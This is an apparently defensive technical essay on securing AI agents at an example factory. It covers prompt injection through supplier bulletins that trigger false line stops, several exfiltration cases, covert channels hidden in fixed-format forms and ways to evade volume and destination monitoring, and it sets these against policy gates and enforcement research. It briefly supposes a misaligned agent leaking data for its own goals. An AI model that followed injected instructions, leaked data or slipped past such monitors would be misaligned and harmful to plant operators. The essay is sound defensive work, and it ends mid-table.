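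The Triton attack and the JLR shutdown are evidence of the harm a compromised industrial system can cause, whoever or whatever compromises it, although no rogue AI agent caused either incident.

JLR may have been right to shut everything down. An intruder with access to running systems could have done more damage, and the company could not know at first how far the intrusion had spread. But the shutdown would also have suited an attacker who wanted to stop car production. If a plant's only response to a suspected compromise is to stop, an attacker can halt it by producing convincing signs of an intrusion, without controlling any machines.

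Automatic defences can make this easier to exploit. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a defence agent that researchers at KTH, a Swedish university, trained on a replica of an industrial network with two water tanks. The agent uses six packet counts, which measure network traffic, to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, or reset a supervisory computer, one of the tank processes or every computer in two parts of the network. A reset can briefly interrupt production.

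The best version of the agent performed nearly as well as one that could see the true state of the network, but it used a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real plant would not have. An attacker who knew which traffic triggered a reset might generate it on purpose so that the defence agent caused the interruption. The researchers did not test this and leave operational safety to future work.

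### AI agents and industrial equipment in 2026

There seems to be no published case of a plant's own AI agent stopping or damaging equipment, though companies have little reason to publicise one. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns people using AI to attack industrial systems from outside.

In August, the US National Security Agency, CISA and other agencies published an advisory on attacks against Siemens controllers in critical US sectors. Kovacs (2026), in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*, reports that the attackers used AI. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, describes Iran-linked groups as the suspects in a series of attacks on US water systems that same month. In these cases AI was the attackers' tool, so the attacks are not evidence that a factory's own agents had gone rogue.

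A laboratory test provides better evidence of what agents can do against a plant. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the US consultancy Booz Allen set AI models to work in an isolated OT laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromise at the edge of the network to the industrial control network, and they moved physical equipment within minutes.

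Booz Allen's models were carrying out an attack in a laboratory, so their success rate does not predict how often a maintenance agent would attempt one. Their success still weakens the common reassurance that an attacker needs months to learn how a particular plant works. At the example plant, no agent has permission to write to a controller. But if the network would still carry a command from the agents' server to a controller, a capable compromised agent might find that route.

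### More than an on/off choice

Some invented figures show why accepting stop requests without approval is a reasonable policy against honest mistakes. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $4,000 and ignoring a genuine fault costs $200,000. If *p* is the probability that a reported fault is genuine, stopping is cheaper on average when:

*p* × $200,000 > $4,000, so *p* > 2%

The plant should therefore stop even if 19 out of 20 reports are false. An attacker can exploit this, because a report needs only a little credibility to justify a stop.

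The result changes if the MES has a third option, which is to let the machine finish its cycle and then hold it at low pressure for ten minutes while an engineer checks the reading. The hold costs $300. If the fault is genuine, the line still has to stop, and there is a 10% chance that the machine breaks during the hold. The average cost is then $300 + *p* × ($20,000 + $4,000).

| Chance that the fault is genuine | Ignore the report | Hold and check | Stop at once |
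|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | $540 | $4,000 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $12,300 | $4,000 |

Holding costs least when a report is doubtful, and an immediate stop costs least once the chance of a genuine fault exceeds about 15%. Under this policy, five false reports would cost the plant $1,500 instead of $20,000, provided the engineer recognises each one as false. The policy fails if an attacker can make a false report look more than 15% likely to be genuine, so the plant should base its estimate on the sensor readings, not on how serious the agent makes the fault sound.

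Other processes need other intermediate options. A reactor can stop taking in chemicals and keep its cooling on, and a furnace can hold its temperature without new material. A plant can also switch off its agents and let the ordinary controllers continue with the last approved settings, if staff still know how to run the lines without the agents. Engineers have to design and test these options in advance, because they will have little time to do so during an attack.

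### Who should decide on a safety stop

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against using language models for safety decisions in OT, mainly because the models may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on their own. Developers also usually build randomness into a model's output, so the same readings may not lead to the same decision twice. AI systems may fail to meet the strict certification standards for safety equipment. If a model gives operators false information, it could lead to unsafe conditions, damaged equipment or halted production.

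It is debatable whether the maintenance agent makes safety decisions. Its stops protect machines, and the separate safety system protects people. But the agencies cite a definition of safety from the US standards institute NIST that includes freedom from damage to equipment and property. By that definition, an agent that stops a line to save a pump makes a safety decision, and the example plant goes against the agencies' advice.

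The plant could follow the advice and keep the agent. A conventional program in the controller could stop the line whenever a pump's vibration or oil temperature crossed a fixed limit. The controller would then handle urgent faults, and the agent would only have to recommend repairs hours or days ahead, when the shift manager has time to check the evidence. The agencies also recommend failsafe mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control when its AI system fails.

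A fixed limit might miss a problem that a good agent would catch, such as a pump whose vibration, temperature and power use are all slightly high but within their limits. The agent's warning could then wait too long for approval. The plant would occasionally lose a pump this way, but nobody could stop the line by hiding an instruction for the agent in a service bulletin.

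## Taking data out of the factory

A maintenance agent that could only recommend repairs could still send process settings to the intruder through its questions to suppliers. Unlike a line stoppage, the leak cannot be reversed once someone else has the settings for four products.

### Which data matter, and for how long

CISA and ASD's ACSC name two kinds of OT data that operators should protect first. Engineering configuration data include network diagrams, asset inventories, logic diagrams and documents on safety and the order of operations. These data stay useful to an intruder for a long time. A network diagram, for example, is useful until somebody rebuilds the network. Ephemeral data are measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow rate. A reading can reveal what a plant is doing at that moment, but it soon goes out of date. An AI model trained on such readings may retain traces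 of them for much longer.

The data the intruder took fall between the two. A melt temperature setting may take weeks of trials to find, and it stays valid for as long as the plant makes the part. A reading is soon out of date, but on a line that runs well, readings stay close to the setting. Anyone who collects an hour of readings can average them to estimate the setting, so a plant should protect a long series of readings as carefully as the settings.

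Data also become more sensitive in bulk. The agencies warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan an attack with a more targeted physical effect. The example plant's historian holds this kind of data, and the maintenance agent can read it.

### Exfiltration, accidental leaks and authorised sharing

An unauthorised transfer of data out of the plant is exfiltration if someone arranged it to obtain the data. This is usually an attacker, although a misaligned agent might also send data out to pursue its own goal. A transfer that nobody arranged is an accidental leak. For example, an agent asking an outside service about a noisy pump might paste in the whole process sheet because extra context tends to get better answers.

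Sharing is authorised when the plant has agreed which data a supplier may receive and for what purpose. The example plant approved the recipient but never decided which data a technical question may contain, so the maintenance agent's messages look like authorised sharing. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to agree a data usage policy with their vendors that covers storage, encryption and communication paths. The policy can also forbid training on operational data. If the plant's policy limited pump questions to pump data, including a melt temperature would break the rule, whether an intruder or an overhelpful agent had added it.

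### Three conditions for exfiltration

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by sending the private data out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the conditions is missing.

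The maintenance agent meets all three conditions, and each has a use:

| What the plant removes | How | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | An engineer reads each supplier document and types any new limits into a form, which is all the agent sees | Staff time, and new limits reach the agent late |
| Private data | The agent gets vibration, oil temperature and power use, but no process settings | The agent may mistake the extra load from a heavier part for a worn pump |
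| Channel out | The agent drafts questions and an engineer sends them | Answers take hours longer, and the engineer has to read every draft properly |

The engineer has to retype the limits because forwarding the bulletin, even after reading it, would also forward the hidden instruction. The supplier's replies to the agent's questions are also untrusted and need the same treatment.

Removing the external channel probably disrupts the plant least, because the agent only occasionally needs to ask a supplier something. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, makes the same judgement about AI products in general. But removing the channel would not have prevented the five stops. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers them because its third condition is broader: the agent can "change state or communicate externally". Under Meta's rule, an agent that meets all three conditions in one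 session should be supervised, for example through human approval. A maintenance agent that drafts questions without sending them but can still stop a line would pass Willison's test but still meet all three of Meta's conditions.

Checking one agent at a time can also miss a route for data to leave the factory. Even if the maintenance agent could no longer send questions to suppliers, it could put melt temperatures in a fault report, and the purchasing agent could copy them into the notes on an order. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends reviewing capabilities in combination as well as alone, because access to sensitive data plus the ability to send messages outside creates a path for disclosure. At the example plant, that review has to cover all six agents together.

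### EchoLeak

A vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files, shows the three conditions in a widely used product. An attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant could retrieve that email along with internal documents and send confidential details to the attacker in a web request.

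Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak is evidence only that such a theft was possible in a deployed assistant.

The researchers got past Copilot's filter for malicious instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of permitted web destinations. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside emails from internal documents in the model's input, but admit that the assistant might then ignore relevant information.

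A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. Matsuoka notes that the outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's network monitoring might not record it. The same could happen at a factory whose agents run on a provider's servers.

### Leakage between agents

Sensitive data can spread widely inside a multi-agent system before any of it leaves. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this with 1,000 invented office tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 sensitive items, of which the agents needed three. The study ran each task on each of five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. It counted a leak whenever an unneeded item appeared, even if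 the item stayed inside the system.

| Where an unneeded item appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The two-agent teams leaked less in their final outputs but more overall. In 41.7% of runs, the final output was clean but a message or the memory contained something it should not have. An auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed these runs, which made up about 60% of all runs with a leak.

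Most of this leakage was over-sharing rather than theft. Half of the tasks involved no attack, and messages leaked in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 66 to 71% of the runs under attack. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that over-sharing between trusted agents is not in itself a breach. But it exposes data to an agent that doesn't need them, and an attacker may later compromise that agent.

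A smaller test, with 100 tasks per model, more closely resembles the maintenance agent's supplier questions. Depending on the model, agents passed sensitive data the task didn't require to external tools in 62 to 86% of cases. Messages leaked data in 28% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96% with Mistral Large. Because the models date from 2024 and differed this widely, the rates may not hold for current models or for factory data.

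El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested defences. A filter on final outputs cut leaks there from 48% to 1%, but leaks through messages and memory stayed at 31%. An interceptor that masked unneeded items inside the system cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. At the example plant, such an interceptor could remove melt temperatures from fault reports before the purchasing agent saw them. It would have to recognise paraphrases such as "We run this material almost as hot as it will go" as well as numbers, because about four in five of the leaks that the researchers classified were paraphrases.

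### Why a limit on volume fails

Factory settings take up very little space. Suppose the settings for one product are 200 numbers of 4 bytes each:

200 × 4 bytes = 800 bytes

Eight questions to suppliers, each carrying 100 bytes (about one line of text), would be enough to send out all the stolen data. If the plant's monitoring raised an alarm when an agent sent more than a megabyte in a day, these 800 bytes would use less than a thousandth of the allowance. A limit low enough to block the theft would also block ordinary questions.

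A baseline for the number of questions, like the one for stops, would work better because eight questions in two days would stand out. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend tracking outgoing data by asset and identity, which would at least show which agent caused the increase. An intruder who spread the eight questions over a month would still look normal.

### Lists of permitted destinations

A network can refuse every connection except those to listed addresses. This control is strong because it does not depend on a model detecting anything suspicious. It would block an attempt to send the settings to an unknown server, but in the example the intruder is inside an approved supplier's systems, so the list would not stop the transfer.

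A listed address can also belong to a service with many customers. Willison describes a demonstration against Anthropic's Claude Cowork in January 2026, in which the list of permitted destinations included Anthropic's own file service. An attacker with an account there could make the agent send a victim's files to that account. A plant that lists a large cloud provider has the same problem, because the address does not determine which customer receives the data.

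OpenAI offers ChatGPT users an optional setting that goes further. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off several features, including agent mode. Malicious instructions can still get in and distort an answer, and OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting will stop all data leaks. For apps that a company connects to ChatGPT, OpenAI advises administrators to consider who can see the effect of each action. This test is useful for the plant's supplier messages, because anyone who has broken into the supplier's systems can read them.

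The plant could store copies of supplier catalogues and manuals. A separate program would download them each night, and the agents would search the copies. No search terms would then leave the plant, but any instruction hidden in a manual would still arrive with the download.

Models have become harder to hijack. Willison reports that in a test Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models in the automatic mode of its coding tool. The attempts came from 72 prepared scenarios, so the test is weaker evidence of how the models would resist an attacker who studies one plant and keeps adjusting the attack. Limits on outgoing data remain useful because they still apply when the model is fooled.

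### Fixed-format questions

Free text gives the agent room to include anything. The plant could replace it with a form that has three fields: one of 512 part numbers, one of 64 fault codes and one of four levels of urgency. Choosing among 512 options conveys 9 bits of information, 64 options convey 6 bits and four options convey 2, so one form can carry at most 17 bits. The 800 bytes are 6,400 bits:

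6,400 ÷ 17 ≈ 377 forms

At two forms a day, the theft would take more than six months instead of eight messages.

The form gives much weaker protection to a single valuable number. A melt temperature between 180 and 300 °C, to the nearest degree, needs only 7 bits, so one form could carry it in code. Such narrow channels have worked in practice. Willison reports that in July 2026 a researcher got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer only through the links it chose to open. Anthropic has since closed that route.

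If each form also has to match an open work order, the agent can no longer choose the part number and fault code freely, so it has little room to hide data in them. The drawback is that an unusual fault may not fit any of the 64 fault codes, and an engineer then has to write to the supplier.

### Tracking where data came from

Software can also label data and check the labels before anything leaves the plant. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, a tool that marks each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The labels follow the content through tool calls. At the example plant, the pump bulletin would be untrusted and the process settings private. A question based on both would carry both labels, and a rule could block it from being sent.

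This works even if nobody recognises the hidden instruction, but it is imprecise. Once the agent has read the bulletin, the software cannot determine which of the agent's later sentences the bulletin influenced, so it has to treat them all as untrusted. Every later question that contains private data would need approval until the agent started again with an empty record. The labels also have to stay attached when one agent writes to another. If the maintenance agent's report reaches the purchasing agent as plain text without labels, the purchasing agent's software cannot detect that the report contains process settings.

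### One-way transfer

A one-way link lets data leave the OT network and blocks all traffic in the other direction. The strictest form, a data diode, has only a transmitter on the OT side and only a receiver on the other. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend one-way transfer for data that must reach business networks. They also recommend passing the data through an audited staging buffer, an intermediate store where staff can check it.

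If the example plant had moved its agents to the business side of such a link and given them a copy of the historian, the maintenance agent could not have stopped either line, because no request could have travelled back to the MES. The plant would also have lost much of its automation. The scheduling agent could not have changed jobs and the quality agent could not have held a batch, so staff would have had to enter each change themselves.

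The link protects the machines from commands, but it would not have kept the process settings secret, because the copied data sit on the same side as the agents and their connection to suppliers. The way to protect the settings is to leave them out of the copy. The agencies suggest exporting only the features or summaries that an AI system needs. For pump maintenance, those might be hourly figures for vibration, oil temperature and power use. An intruder who took over the agent could then learn how worn the pumps were, but not the temperature at which the plant melts its plastic.

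## Policy constraints on what an agent may do

An agent cannot leak process settings it never receives, even when following a hidden instruction to do so. Policy constraints similarly block actions the agent is not allowed to take. Something outside the agent's model enforces these constraints, so they keep working after an attacker has taken over the model.

### Instructions, permissions and enforced policies

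The example plant could write "never stop a line for more than 30 minutes" into the maintenance agent's standing instructions, but the instruction has no effect if the model follows the pump bulletin instead. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences that rely on wording alone, such as telling the model to ignore every command except the user's task. All three were ineffective on ASB, a collection of attacks on agents. Newer models resist hidden instructions better than GPT-4o, the model in that test, but if a model only usually refuses them, the plant still has no fixed limit on what the agent can do.

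A permission is a setting in a system the agent connects to, and it determines which actions the agent's account can perform. The manufacturing execution system (MES) accepts stop requests from the maintenance agent's account, but the controllers accept nothing from it, so a hijacked model's attempt to write to a controller fails. Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its task requires.

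Permissions are coarse, because an account that may stop a line once may also stop it fifty times. An enforced policy adds conditions, such as how long a stop may last or what else must be running. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) says that an injection may still make a hijacked agent attempt a prohibited action, but the policy will refuse it. The policy does not protect the agent's reasoning. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes the same approach, treating the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything.

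### The policy gate

A policy gate is the component that every tool call must pass. Suppose the example plant puts one between its agents and the MES. Monday's first stop request would then go through six steps:

1. **Proposed call.** The agent's software sends the gate a request to stop line 1 for 30 minutes.
2. **Identity.** The gate checks the credential to establish which agent sent the request.
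3. **Current state.** The gate asks the MES whether line 2 is running and how long each line has stood still during the shift. It does not take these facts from the agent.
4. **Rule.** The gate looks for the rule that covers this request in this state.
5. **Decision.** The gate allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person.
6. **Record.** The gate logs the request, the facts it used, the rule and the decision where no agent can change them.

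The gate has to repeat the identity and state checks for every call. ASD's ACSC warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

Some rules depend on facts that no database holds, such as whether a value came from the plant's staff or from a supplier's document. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model to fill in particular fields with such facts and leaves the decision to fixed rules. An attacker who fools the model can corrupt a field but cannot set the decision directly.

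The gate works only if agents cannot bypass it. The MES must therefore accept stop requests only from the gate, because a hijacked maintenance agent could otherwise send them directly to the MES. The agents must also have no way to change the gate's rules or counters.

An agent can continue its task after a refusal. In tests of *SecureClaw* (2026), letting agents continue raised the share of useful work they completed by 16 percentage points on ASB and by 27 on a second benchmark, without letting more attacks through. But explaining the refusal also helps an attacker find the limit. The plant could tell the agent that a request needs approval without revealing how many minutes remain.

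### What a gate can enforce

Some rules are impossible for any gate to enforce, however well its programmers build it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before a step that would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. The term has nothing to do with safety systems in factories. It means a rule of the form "this never happens", for which every violation occurs at a definite step:

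if a run breaks the rule, there is a step *i* such that every possible continuation from step *i* also breaks it

"The agent never stops both lines at once" is a safety property. The violation occurs when the second line stops, and nothing later can undo it. The gate can prevent the violation by refusing the request to stop the second line.

The requirement that every line the agent stops eventually runs again is not a safety property. However long a line has been stopped, it could still restart, so the monitor can never establish a violation. Halting the agent would not restart the line. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

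A deadline such as "the line runs again within 30 minutes" has a definite moment of violation, so it is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains this by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can block logins for three minutes after a failure because it controls the logins, but it cannot guarantee that a delivery follows a request within three minutes because it can only observe time passing.

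At the example plant, the gate controls stop requests but not restarts, because an operator has to inspect the machine first. The rule "A stop may last at most 30 minutes" could therefore limit either the requested length of a stop or its actual length. The gate can enforce only the first, by refusing any request for a longer stop.

*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) discusses more powerful monitors that can replace, suppress or insert actions, which lets them enforce some rules about what must eventually happen. Such a monitor could send a restart command at minute 30, but EU machinery law restricts automatic restarts.

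*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies these results to agents whose actions are irreversible. Suppose every payment must eventually be confirmed. A monitor that can delay actions could hold each payment until its confirmation arrives. A gate that must decide at once cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot retract a payment it has allowed and should not refuse one that would have been confirmed. It can, however, enforce a daily cap on the total paid to each recipient, because that needs only a counter per recipient. A counter can also be used to cap minutes of stopped production.

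Schneider's analysis also helps explain why tracking private data through an agent blocks so many harmless messages. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, but a monitor can check only what the agent wrote. The monitor can therefore prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking every message written after the agent has read a private file.

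### A policy for the example plant

Suppose the plant works three eight-hour shifts and starts with one rule:

```
allow stop(line, minutes) if minutes <= 30
```

This looks strict, but an agent can send the same request again as soon as the line restarts:

48 stops × 30 minutes = 1,440 minutes = 24 hours

Forty-eight permitted stops fill a day, and the agent can do this to both lines. The next version adds a limit on the total per shift and a ban on stopping both lines at once:

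```
when an agent requests stop(line, minutes):
    refuse  if the agent is not the maintenance agent
    refuse  if minutes > 30
    hold    if the other line is stopped or about to stop
    hold    if minutes already stopped this shift,
               on both lines together, + minutes > 60
    allow   otherwise, and reserve the minutes at once

when a stop has lasted 30 minutes:
    alert the shift manager

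refuse every request that no rule covers
```

The gate applies the first rule that matches. "Hold" means the shift manager decides. The gate reserves the minutes immediately because two requests might arrive in the same second. If it checked both before counting either, it could stop both lines.

The two lines together can run for 48 hours a day. If staff restart each line on time, the rules limit the production time that the agent can take without approval:

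| Rules in force | Most line-hours lost in a day |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes per stop | 48 |
| Also never both lines at once | 24 |
| Also 60 minutes per shift | 3 |

An attacker could still stop a line for the last hour of one shift and the first hour of the next. Counting downtime over any eight hours, instead of by shift, prevents this.

The more serious weakness is that staff may not restart the line on time. The five stops in the original attack would all pass this policy if the agent asked for 30 minutes each time, at most once per shift. If each inspection took two hours, the plant would lose ten hours. The gate should count the minutes a line actually stood still, but that would only hold further requests in the same shift.

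A weekly limit would help. If the gate held every stop after the third in a week, the manager would see the fourth and fifth. The two lines together average two genuine stops a week. If stops occur independently, about one attack-free week in seven would have four or more. That seems a tolerable number of extra decisions.

Several attacks remain:

- **Using up the allowance.** An attacker can spend the hour on false faults, so that the gate holds a genuine request later in the shift. This is another reason to let the controllers handle urgent faults.
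- **Stopping production without a stop request.** A compromised quality agent could put every batch on hold, or the scheduling agent could keep moving jobs until a line had nothing to make.
- **Leaking data.** None of these rules applies to questions sent to suppliers.
- **Persuading the manager.** A well-written false report may get a held request approved.

OWASP warns that agents can get around the limits on individual tools by combining several tools. One remedy is to limit the effect instead, for example with a single plant-wide allowance for lost production that covers stops, batch holds and schedule changes, whichever agent causes them. The gate would then need to monitor all six agents because, as Yang and colleagues point out in their review of multi-agent security, a defence can support claims only about the interactions it can observe.

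### Writing and changing the rules

Even this small policy needed several corrections, and real policies are longer. The test policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules, seven of which exist only to protect secrets, plus many lists of permitted items and exemptions. To find mistakes, Tether's developers state what the policy should guarantee and have a language model try to prove it in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. If the guarantee fails, the model may find a sequence of permitted actions that breaks it. For the plant's one-line policy, 48 stops would be such a sequence. A proof covers only what the rules permit, so it would not reveal that inspections take two hours.

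A language model can also write the rules, with mixed results. *AgentSpec* (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for agents that run code and for self-driving cars. The rules caught 87% of risky code in the test cases and prevented five of eight traffic violations. In a test with a household robot, the model turned a vague requirement about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. A model asked to "prevent unnecessary stops" might similarly forbid all stops.

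*NOMOS* (2026) uses a model to translate written policies into rules and a separate program to check the rules before the gate uses them. In two test settings, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% and from 30.8% to 6.9%. The gate blocked every payment to an attacker's own account. But in 2.8% of banking tests with one model and 7.9% with another, the attack diverted money to someone the user had paid before. The pump attack exploits the same weakness, because its recipient is an approved supplier.

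A plant also has to change its rules, and an attacker may try to get a limit raised. In Progent, a system built by Shi and colleagues, a language model can propose new rules during a task, and a conventional program compares them with the old ones. If the new rules permit nothing extra, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve it. In their tests, only 6% of changes needed approval. With this system, the coordinator at the example plant could lower the stop allowance by itself during a busy week but would need approval to raise it.

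### Enforcement systems in tests

CaMeL, one of the best-known designs, limits what untrusted text can influence. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it divides the work between two language models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined model reads untrusted material but cannot call tools. An interpreter, a program that carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. In tests with a single agent, this design stopped nearly all prompt injections.

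At the example plant, the plan might be to read the bulletin, extract the new oil temperature limit, compare it with the readings in the historian and request a stop if the oil is too hot. An instruction in the bulletin to send process settings to the supplier would have no effect, because the plan contains no such step.

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents a CaMeL design and hid an instruction in a database. The first agent fetched the data, and the second, a coordinator, included a summary of it in an order to the third, which sends messages. Every agent worked as designed, but the third treats the coordinator's orders as trusted, so it followed the hidden instruction and emailed the data to the attacker.

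The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, separates each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads the values. Untrusted data can still influence which step of a plan comes next, so a false temperature limit in the bulletin could cause a stop. The plant would therefore also need its limits on stops.

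*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses four components, mostly language models, to read every message and action, record relevant facts as true or false, and check those facts against logical rules. This covers rules about meaning, such as "do not publish sensitive information", which numerical checks cannot handle. But an attacker may be able to fool the models that record the facts.

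The tests measured different things, so the figures do not rank the systems:

| System | Security result | Effect on legitimate work | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues | Successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0% | About 25 points fewer tasks completed; 14 with the two strongest models | Not reported |
| *NOMOS* | Rule violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% and from 30.8% to 6.9% | Improved in one setting | Microseconds per decision |
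| Progent, Shi and colleagues | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little change | Not reported |
| *AgentSpec* | A robot completed none of the hazardous tasks | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1 to 3 milliseconds per check |
| QuadSentinel, Yang and colleagues | Blocked 85.2% of unsafe cases | Blocked 2.3% of safe cases | 33% more running time |

Attack success rates varied widely between the models in the multi-CaMeL average. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1 but 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attackers who adapt, because large red-team exercises have broken every leading model tested. For a plant that already uses a strong model, the gate mainly adds a guarantee, and these tests can't measure its value.

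The 25-point drop is the most relevant loss here because it was measured on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about maintaining industrial equipment. Almost all of it came from giving each agent a CaMeL design. Protecting the messages between agents lowered the score by only about three more points, and by less than one with the two strongest models. The AgentSpec result is also close to factory work, as the agent controlled a robot arm. However, its developers knew the benchmark's risks when they wrote the rules, so the perfect score is little evidence that the rules would stop hazards nobody anticipated.

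*Sapien* shows the limits of fixed rules. It blocked over 90% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. On longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools that the agent needed, it blocked about twice as many attacks as a plain list of permitted tools did. Most of the attacks that got through depended on the meaning of the data. A gate can check that a question to a supplier names an approved recipient, but it can't recognise a melt temperature described in words without another kind of check.

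Delay is rarely a reason to avoid a gate. In SecureClaw's tests, a simple policy lookup took roughly 13 to 32 milliseconds, and a slower check spread over several computers took about 150 to 170. A language model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond. The slow part of Sapien is writing a new policy for each task, but a plant whose agents have fixed duties could write the policies in advance.

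### The cost of refusing good actions

A gate that refuses everything satisfies every safety property, so a low attack rate alone does not show that a policy is good. When its two-stage final decision was replaced with a single stage, QuadSentinel caught every unsafe case but blocked 34% of the safe ones.

Ray shows that this trade-off has a limit. For each rate of missed violations, the information available about a request sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions, which no combination of rules and models can beat using the same information. The plant can lower that minimum only by giving the gate more information, such as the pump's vibration readings. Ray adds that tests on recorded runs can mislead, because an agent may behave differently after a refusal.

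Blocking an agent's actions sometimes improves its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short programs that checked an agent's proposed changes to a database. The agent completed more tasks when these programs blocked forbidden changes, because some of those changes would have damaged the data beyond repair. The example plant might benefit similarly if the gate blocked an agent from scheduling a job on a line about to stop for maintenance.

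### How much authority an agent should have

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise operators to limit agents to low-risk tasks and require human approval for every high-impact action. They say the operators or designers, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. Their examples include system resets and "network egress", meaning data that leaves the network. Under that advice, a person would have to approve the maintenance agent's questions to suppliers and probably its stop requests.

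The strongest published case for giving agents more authority is Yokogawa's work at the Fadhili gas plant. The process changes continuously, so a person could hardly approve every adjustment, and requiring approval would lose much of the saving in steam and power. Yokogawa relied instead on staged testing and the plant's existing safety functions. The evidence is the company's own account of one plant, but it shows that limits on authority can replace approval of each action.

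The agencies also recommend phased deployment, with more autonomy as operators gain experience, and want operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The two positions differ mainly on whether a high-impact action can ever become routine enough for an agent to take without approval.

One argument against requiring approval everywhere is fatigue. Suppose a manager needs two minutes to check each of the example plant's 300 potentially damaging actions a day:

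300 × 2 minutes = 10 hours a day

No manager would keep checking 300 decisions properly for long at two minutes each. Progent handled 94% of rule changes automatically. If fixed rules could settle the same share of the manager's decisions, 18 would remain, which would take 36 minutes. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems fail, but give no threshold.

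Shi and colleagues simulated an extreme case of fatigue, in which the user approves every request for wider permissions. Attacks in AgentDojo succeeded only 1.0% of the time, compared with 39.9% without Progent. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every request, no attacks succeeded. Because the careless user was simulated, the result does not measure how tired people behave. It does suggest that a gate can still stop most attacks when approval fails, provided that it rarely depends on approval.

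Waiting for an answer also has a price. Take the earlier figures of $4,000 for an unnecessary stop and $200,000 for a broken machine, and suppose that a genuine fault has a 1% chance of breaking the machine in each minute of waiting. If *p* is the probability that the fault is genuine, each minute costs *p* × $2,000 on average. A manager who always recognises a false report saves (1 − *p*) × $4,000. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer comes within:

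2 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* minutes

| Chance that the fault is genuine | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 5% | 38 minutes |
| 20% | 8 minutes |
| 50% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 13 seconds |

Approval therefore works for doubtful reports but is nearly useless for convincing ones. The plant also has to decide what the gate does if nobody answers. For a stop request, the gate could allow it once the time in the table has passed, because a broken machine costs far more than a needless stop. For a message to a supplier, the gate should keep waiting, because a late question does little harm and nobody can recall a leaked setting.

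The same reasoning leads to different levels of authority for different actions, instead of one level for each agent:

| Action | If it is wrong | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|
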